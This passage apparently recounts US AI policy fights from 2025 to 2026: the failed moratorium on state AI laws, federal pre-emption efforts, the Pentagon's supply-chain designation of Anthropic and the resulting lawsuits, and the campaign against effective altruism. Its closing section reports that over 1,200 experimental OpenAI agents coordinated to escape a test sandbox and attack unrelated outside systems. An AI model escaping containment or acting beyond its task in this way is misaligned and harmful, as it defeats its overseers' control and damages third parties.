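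Supporters of the ban feared 50 different sets of rules. A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI startup, said the ban would stop California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China". Supporters also pointed out that Congress has the power to regulate commerce between states.

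The patchwork of state AI laws is a real problem, especially for a small company that can't afford lawyers to follow every state. That is a reason to set a national standard, but the House bill didn't contain one. It would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them, and companies with that protection would have had little reason to help Congress write a law.

Republicans could pass the budget bill through reconciliation without Democratic votes, but the Senate's Byrd Rule bars reconciliation bills from including measures that have only an incidental effect on the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. States could still regulate AI if they gave up the money.

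According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Cruz's supporters said that only $500 million in new money was at stake, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program. That risk gave governors who had never thought much about AI a reason to object.

### How the compromise failed

By late June the opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, organized the governors' letter. In it, the governors praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a measure that would take away states' power to protect their citizens.

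In the Senate, the loudest Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. She agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

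To qualify for the exemption, a law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported. Nearly any useful rule burdens the system it regulates, so a company could have argued in court that a child safety law didn't qualify. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group that grew out of effective altruism, published an analysis of the wording that night. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

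Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of a popular right-wing podcast, was meanwhile pressing Blackburn to oppose the ban. He and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, had less than a day to persuade her. According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, the votes for the ban appeared to be in place at the start of that Monday. Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Both men also reportedly called Blackburn's office. Davis said he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Cruz.

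Lutnick and Sacks had endorsed the ban, but Trump never said anything specific about it in public (Axios, 2025). This probably made it much easier for Republicans to oppose the ban, because they could vote against the technology industry without voting against Trump.

Late on Monday, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz saw that he was losing and voted for the amendment too. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban.

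The fight was closer than the final margin suggests. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, opponents needed only four Republicans. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had already rebelled. Blackburn was the fourth, and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment, was the fifth. The other Republicans switched once the result was clear. If Blackburn had kept to her agreement and persuaded even one or two of the others that it protected children, a five-year ban might well have passed.

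### Why Republicans objected

Many Republicans objected on principle to the federal government restricting state laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the House bill without knowing the ban was in it. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no if she had known. Senate leaders couldn't ignore her because the House had passed the bill by a single vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's version.

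Other opponents worried about children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher and school counselor, feared that the ban would undo child protection measures her legislature had just passed. She didn't oppose AI in general and wanted light regulation, but she told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, warned that the ban's definitions were broad enough to threaten laws requiring pornography sites to check users' ages. The Supreme Court had upheld Texas's law days earlier. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, counted 24 states with such laws.

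The Markup (2025) reported that Republican dissenters also warned about job losses and realistic fake videos. They shared a broad distrust of technology companies. Conservatives who believed social media companies had silenced them during the pandemic saw no reason to exempt the same industry from state law. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed the ban. Its analyst Daniel Cochrane said conservatives all wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

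This faction is the populist right, the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies. Before the dispute over AI, it had already been quarreling with Trump's supporters in the technology industry over other issues, including visas for foreign engineers.

Religious conservatives had more varied views. Joe Allen, who covers AI for Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. But a group of Christian ministers told the White House in a May 2025 letter that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate, but responsibly. One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, mostly worried that AI would replace his students' own thinking. He told them to let AI write an outline but not a manuscript.

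### Where these objections meet existential risk

None of these objections requires believing that AI could kill everyone. Someone can think both that chatbots harm teenagers and that talk of extinction is marketing. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned critic, expressed nearly this view to Woolf, saying that companies talk about doom because they need to raise trillions of dollars and that statistics applied to stored data can't produce an existential risk.

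Addressing the objections can also require different laws. A state can protect children by requiring age checks and parental consent, but these wouldn't stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A small company could still sell a manipulative companion chatbot if the state required safety tests only for the largest models.

Some conservatives nevertheless share AI safety researchers' fear for different reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, traces much of the unease on the right to the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Evangelicals might oppose building a more capable system because humans would lose their place in creation, while researchers might oppose it because humans could lose control to it. Greene made a secular argument close to the researchers' when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will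 be able to do in ten years, so tying states' hands could be dangerous.

The clearest point of agreement was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the statement, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, who had worked in the White House under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

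The two conditions helped make such a coalition possible. A scientist could sign because of the first and a populist because of the second, which would give ordinary people a say over a project run by a few rich companies. Signing was also easy and didn't commit anyone to a particular bill. But the demand was drastic. Two of the best-known voices on the American right were asking for a ban, while California's SB 1047, which many people had called extreme a year earlier, wouldn't have prohibited any kind of AI outright.

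By September 2026, Republican-led Florida had gone beyond signatures and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In Washington that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, so Republican support for states' freedom to regulate AI evidently did not always extend to regulation by Congress.

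### The groups that worked with conservatives

Three advocacy groups made a particular effort to reach Republicans:

- **Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)** works on children's safety and jobs as well as catastrophic risk, so it has something to discuss with lawmakers who find extinction far-fetched. Its president during the fight was Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma.
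- **The AI Policy Network** lobbies Congress about highly capable AI. Mark Beall, its president of government affairs, used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon and usually presents the subject as one of national security.
- **The Alliance for Secure AI** is the most clearly aimed at the right, though it calls itself bipartisan. Steinhauser is a Republican campaign strategist from Texas who helped to organize the Tea Party protests against Obama. In the week of the vote, the group was running new advertisements for audiences on both the left and the right.

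Nonprofits like these don't have to name their donors, so outsiders often can't tell how much of their money comes from people connected to effective altruism. Critics can therefore say they are the same movement with Republican staff. That may be partly true of the funding, but a Republican senator's office could now hear about AI risk from someone who had spent a career electing Republicans, which would seldom have happened in 2023.

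The coalition has limits, because these groups mostly want a strong federal law and regard state laws as a fallback. In Fortune (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance complained that developers lack clear legal duties and called for a federal framework. A conservative who cares most about states' rights might dislike such a framework nearly as much as the ban.

### How much credit the advocates deserve

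Transformer gave AI safety groups "a lot of credit" for the Senate vote. It named ARI, LawAI and Encode (one of SB 1047's sponsors), and said Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. The best evidence of their influence is LawAI's legal analysis. Blackburn had accepted the deal believing that it protected children and artists, and she withdrew within a day of LawAI arguing that it might not protect them.

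But many others were pushing in the same direction. NCOSE had noticed the problem with broad definitions on its own, and child safety groups and the music industry had good reason to study the exemption closely. Governors, attorneys general and Bannon could reach Blackburn more easily than a legal institute could. The threat to broadband funding would have worried states regardless of anyone's views on AI.

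The advocates probably didn't create the opposition, but they may have been decisive in the last two days. Without them, someone else would likely have found the loophole eventually, but the Senate was about to vote and Wednesday would have been too late. The advocates helped most by having specialists ready to read a new legal text overnight and allies ready to pass it on.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, also doubted that AI safety itself had become more popular. He thought the ban would probably have passed if it had covered only laws like SB 1047 on extreme risks. Blackburn's willingness to compromise supports his view, because her exemptions didn't mention catastrophe. He also had little reason to play down the achievement, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

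Blocking the original ban still mattered to the advocates, because it would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53. Gavin Newsom signed that law, a milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The second attempt and the executive order

Republican supporters of pre-emption tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. This time Trump openly supported the effort.

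Conservatives split again. Greene repeated that states must keep the right to pass AI laws. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, calling him a representative of an industry whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for an industry-funded super PAC, explained the resistance differently, telling Weigel that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety bill, was serving the effective altruism movement. That charge was much more plausible for Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, than for Bannon or Sanders.

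In December, congressional leaders left pre-emption out of the defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to a coalition of child safety groups, Bannon's wing of the party, AI safety advocates and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders. According to the article, Scalise and Cruz had hurt their own cause by opening with a ban that offered no serious federal standard in return. AI safety advocates probably mattered less in December than in July. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, Democrats could have blocked the measure even if Republicans had been united.

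After the administration failed in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, directing the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the legal dispute that followed. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order can't repeal them, but the administration could still make them expensive to defend.

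Colorado offers some evidence that this works. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

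In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

### From a ban to a trade

During 2026, the argument in Congress shifted from whether to block state laws to what states should get in exchange. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The same month, Blackburn released a draft of the Trump America AI Act, which would override some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In 2025, she had objected to giving up Tennessee's protections without getting anything in return.

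In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that combined rules for frontier AI with a three-year block on state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within two weeks, 203 state legislators had asked Congress to remove the block. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

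The draft put AI safety advocates in a harder position than the original ban had, because it offered them much of what they wanted. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for LawAI, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping pre-emption.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption when they introduced the bill as the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still protect minors and regulate the people and companies that use AI. This was close to the ban Hashim had imagined a year earlier, which would block safety laws but leave alone most of what populists cared about. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,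 but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill didn't pass, so his prediction was never properly tested. In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan rewrote it to include "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

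By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". So far the shift is mainly among Democrats. Only one of the bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

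## October 2025 to August 2026: the administration's conflict with Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get regulations that would hurt its competitors. In March 2026, the Pentagon labeled the company a risk to national security after it refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Officials brought up effective altruism in both disputes, though the first was mostly about AI regulation and the second about whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product.

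### How Anthropic became a target

The administration had little leverage over AI safety nonprofits, which mostly relied on private donations. Anthropic, by contrast, sold its models to the government, had a well-known chief executive and openly supported regulation. In 2025 it hired several people who had worked on Biden's AI policy: Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of AISI; Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser; and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council.

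Sacks saw Anthropic's hiring of former officials as a sign of the company's loyalties. MRC Free Speech America noted that he linked the hires to Marc Andreessen's story about his meetings with Biden's officials. Companies often hire officials after a change of government, and Anthropic also employed policy staff with Republican ties.

Anthropic also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in the spring of 2025. The ban was part of Trump's budget bill, so the company seemed to be working against the president's main legislative goal. Dario Amodei further annoyed officials by warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. He had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", which probably made relations worse.

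Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast soon discussed Anthropic, effective altruists, Open Philanthropy and Biden's former staff at length, treating them as parts of one left-wing project. They accused the group of wanting to pause AI development, which would have wrecked Anthropic's business. But they also praised Claude and agreed that AI posed some existential risk.

Many AI safety advocates would not have chosen Anthropic to represent them, because they thought it had been too timid about California's SB 1047 and too eager to race against China. But it was the richest and most visible organization that shared some of their concerns, and it had more to lose than they did.

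### Sacks's charge and the replies

The quarrel became much more public in October 2025, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

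Clark had argued in the essay that advanced AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". Engineers can train a model without understanding how it works, so they can't be sure what a more capable one will do. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) traced the disagreement to different expectations. Sacks saw gradual progress and healthy competition, with people still needed to supervise most tasks. Clark thought it was too early to relax, because AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster.

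Sriram Krishnan, Trump's senior adviser on AI, made a more partisan argument. He wrote that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and were angry about losing influence. He also accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". The first charge is truer of the movement's largest donors than of the advocates who worked with both parties. The second is partly right, because developers rarely make a separate model for one state and some advocates hoped California would set a national example.

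On October 21, Amodei responded to what he called "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic, without naming Sacks. He said he strongly agreed with JD Vance that the country should maximize helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimize harmful ones. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) noted that Amodei was using the vice president's words against the White House's AI adviser.

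Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic, also defended the company, calling it "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a major Democratic donor, and Sacks responded by calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump.

Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and said the company had chosen to portray itself as Trump's foe.

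### Testing the capture argument

Sacks's charge has three premises:

1. The rules Anthropic supports favor large AI companies over small ones.
2. Anthropic knows this.
3. Anthropic supports the rules for this reason.

The first premise is doubtful for SB 53, a California law that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse. SB 53 applies only to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Among these, only developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety plan, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic therefore has to comply in full, while a startup with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to write a plan even if it trains a model above the computing threshold. Most startups never come near that threshold. Amodei pointed to the revenue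 exemption in his statement and added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The argument would be stronger if applied to Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic had voluntarily published a safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one would create more new work for a less careful competitor. But writing and publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so Anthropic would probably not gain much of an advantage.

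Sacks had stronger evidence on other policies. In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell advanced chips abroad. If the government had to approve every new model, a startup could run out of money while it waited. SB 53 requires no such approval. Sacks was partly right about chips, because Anthropic had supported a Biden rule that would have required licenses for large sales to many countries. But that rule would mainly have restricted chip makers and foreign data centers, not American startups developing AI.

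Anthropic also could not have been mainly responsible for the "frenzy" in the states, because many of the AI bills covered subjects such as fake videos and discrimination, which had little to do with its work.

The second premise is easy to accept, since everyone in the industry knows that large companies can afford more lawyers. But a company that knows this can also ask legislators to exempt small firms, as Anthropic says it did.

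The third premise has the least support. If Anthropic cared only about profit, it could have kept quiet about state laws and tried to please an administration that bought its products, as several competitors did. Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, one of the company's harsher critics, also accepted that its employees were sincerely worried, but he thought this made them hypocrites because they were building the technology they feared and making it easier for others to do the same.

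The consequences of angering the White House don't prove that Anthropic was sincere. In October 2025, the company couldn't have known how serious they would be, and a reputation for principle may help it recruit researchers and attract cautious customers. People also find it easy to believe in rules that suit their employer. But these are reasons to suspect mixed motives, a much weaker charge than the one Sacks made.

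Sacks later gave up much of the third premise. On the *All-In* podcast on March 27, 2026, he said Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons, but that its policies were a form of regulatory capture either way because they helped big companies keep out new ones. But capture implies self-interest. If Anthropic supports a rule because it sincerely fears a catastrophe, the rule may still be bad for startups, but people would have to judge that by looking at the rule.

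### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks extended his charge from one company to a network of donors. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how people talk about technology. She had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

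Weiss-Blatt has a point when she says that this was not a grassroots movement. A few donors paid for much of the field, and many of its organizations might not have existed without them.

Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure includes efforts to study existential risk as well as to reduce it, and her map includes university laboratories, so the figure doesn't measure spending on propaganda. Open Philanthropy said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and believed AI could speed up science and economic growth. A grant to make a model more reliable isn't meant to scare anyone, though the researchers who receive it may later warn the public.

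As evidence that the money changed public opinion, Sacks cited the survey in which Chinese respondents were much more optimistic about AI than Americans. The two countries differ in so many ways that the survey is weak evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which weren't the fears the billionaires were paying to publicize. The donors may have had more influence on lawmakers and journalists, who are fewer and easier to reach.

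### The contract terms

While Sacks was attacking Anthropic, the Pentagon was an important customer of the company. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

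The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, which the company restricted for ordinary customers. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill targets without adequate human control. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

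In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Amodei agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and weapons. He argued that AI makes it possible to combine and analyze information about Americans in ways lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

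The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that elected leaders choose among the lawful options. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the argument went, a commander might have to check a company's terms of service during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called the company in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a military officer would understandably find it alarming.

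Distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might try to interfere. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use of Claude.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use and the Act would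 be invoked because it was essential.

Amodei refused on February 26. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either restriction.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and wrote of its "defective altruism". He said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

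Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Michael had justified it in a four-page memo calling Anthropic a "hostile party" that could put hidden biases or back doors into Claude. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

The email makes it hard to believe that Michael thought Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. It also suggests that effective altruism was not the real obstacle, because five days after Hegseth denounced the company's ideology, his department was still prepared to buy from it if the two sides could agree on a clause.

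### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in both San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The company said in its court papers that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
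|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Early ruling | Lin paused the measures on March 26 | The judges refused a pause on April 8 |
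| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| On free speech | The government illegally punished Anthropic for criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |

Lin ruled that the designation violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and it no longer argued that Anthropic could access models already installed on military systems. It still argued that it couldn't trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". But as MeriTalk noted, she left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means.

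In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that officials can't end a court's review just by mentioning national security. But he argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a strong reason to cancel a contract, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes uniforms from using Claude to do its accounts, as Hegseth's post seemed to do.

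The D.C. Circuit came closer to Thayer's view. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law didn't require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic couldn't alter an installed model, but it trained every new version, and the military would need new versions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

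Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive because it was listed alongside words like "sabotage", whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could threaten the next supplier with the same designation whenever it wanted better terms.

The rulings only partly follow party lines. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson. The two courts also agree more than the results suggest, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They mainly disagree about whether the Pentagon was punishing speech.

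Anthropic's victory in August didn't remove both designations, because they are separate. Michael was therefore right when he said in early September that the company was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) notes that the petition cites "defective altruism" as evidence of retaliation. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*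 (2026) predicted that it would appeal her August ruling too.

### Ideology, speech and contracts

Hegseth blamed effective altruism, but neither of Anthropic's restrictions depends on it. A person can oppose mass surveillance because they value privacy, or oppose autonomous weapons because they don't want soldiers and civilians to die by mistake. The supporters who filed briefs for Anthropic, few of whom had any obvious connection to the movement, included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google.

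The restriction on weapons was partly about AI safety, since Amodei thought Claude might behave unreliably without close supervision. The restriction on surveillance was more about political power. In a January essay, Amodei had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and asked democracies to draw firm limits on their own use of AI.

In a memo to employees on February 27, which the press later obtained, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its two restrictions. The evidence is strongest for the last reason, since the contract negotiations broke down over those restrictions. There is little sign that Anthropic's support for regulation mattered to Hegseth, though it plainly mattered to Sacks.

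Politics probably affected the severity of the punishment more than it affected the original disagreement. The Pentagon could have ended the contract quietly and accepted Amodei's offer to help with the transition. Instead, Trump and Hegseth denounced the company as left-wing and tried to cut it off from thousands of other businesses. A company with allies in the White House might have lost the same contract without being denounced or threatened with the loss of other business.

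### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic's next model gave the two sides a reason to talk. On April 7, the company announced Project Glasswing, a program that limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. A criminal or foreign government with the same abilities could have attacked banks, hospitals or military networks, so federal officials wanted to understand what the model could do and protect their own systems before others gained them.

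The danger was substantial, though perhaps smaller than the first reports suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI was less sure how much the model helped people find flaws in practice.

Anthropic briefed senior officials before it gave outside organizations access to Mythos. On April 17, Amodei and White House officials held talks that the company called "productive and constructive". According to news reports around that time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government never explained why it would work this closely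 with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

AI safety advocates had argued for years that frontier models would become a national security problem, and Mythos made this much easier for officials to see. The model also gave Anthropic access to officials that lobbying had not. But the talks were only about Mythos and didn't settle the contract dispute. The day after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation. In June, Hegseth declined to reconsider it.

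The reasons relations worsened again after April are less clear. The continuing lawsuits must have made cooperation awkward, and Anthropic was funding a group that supported candidates who favored AI regulation. Personal dislike also played a part. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, in one official's words, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. People around the president thought the company employed too many Biden-era liberals and strange Californians.

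Fear of AI only partly explains the hostility. After AI agents hacked outside companies during the summer, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for slower development, but Trump's allies still treated Amodei as the chief spokesman for AI safety. By late September, a memo circulating in the White House described him as one of the people who built effective altruism, a movement he says he never joined.

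## September 2026: the administration's campaign against effective altruism

On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported slowing the development of the most powerful AI. Two days later, Donald Trump called the danger a hoax. That week his administration began attacking effective altruism, which it presented as the source of the alarm. Effective altruists had helped fund and organize some of the advocacy, but there is no good evidence that they arranged the events that frightened people that summer.

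### The break-ins

On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test. Agents are AI programs that can carry out tasks without constant supervision. According to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative *Stanford Review*, more than 1,200 of them worked together to get out of their isolated test environment and into real computer systems. As Dario Amodei later stressed, they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

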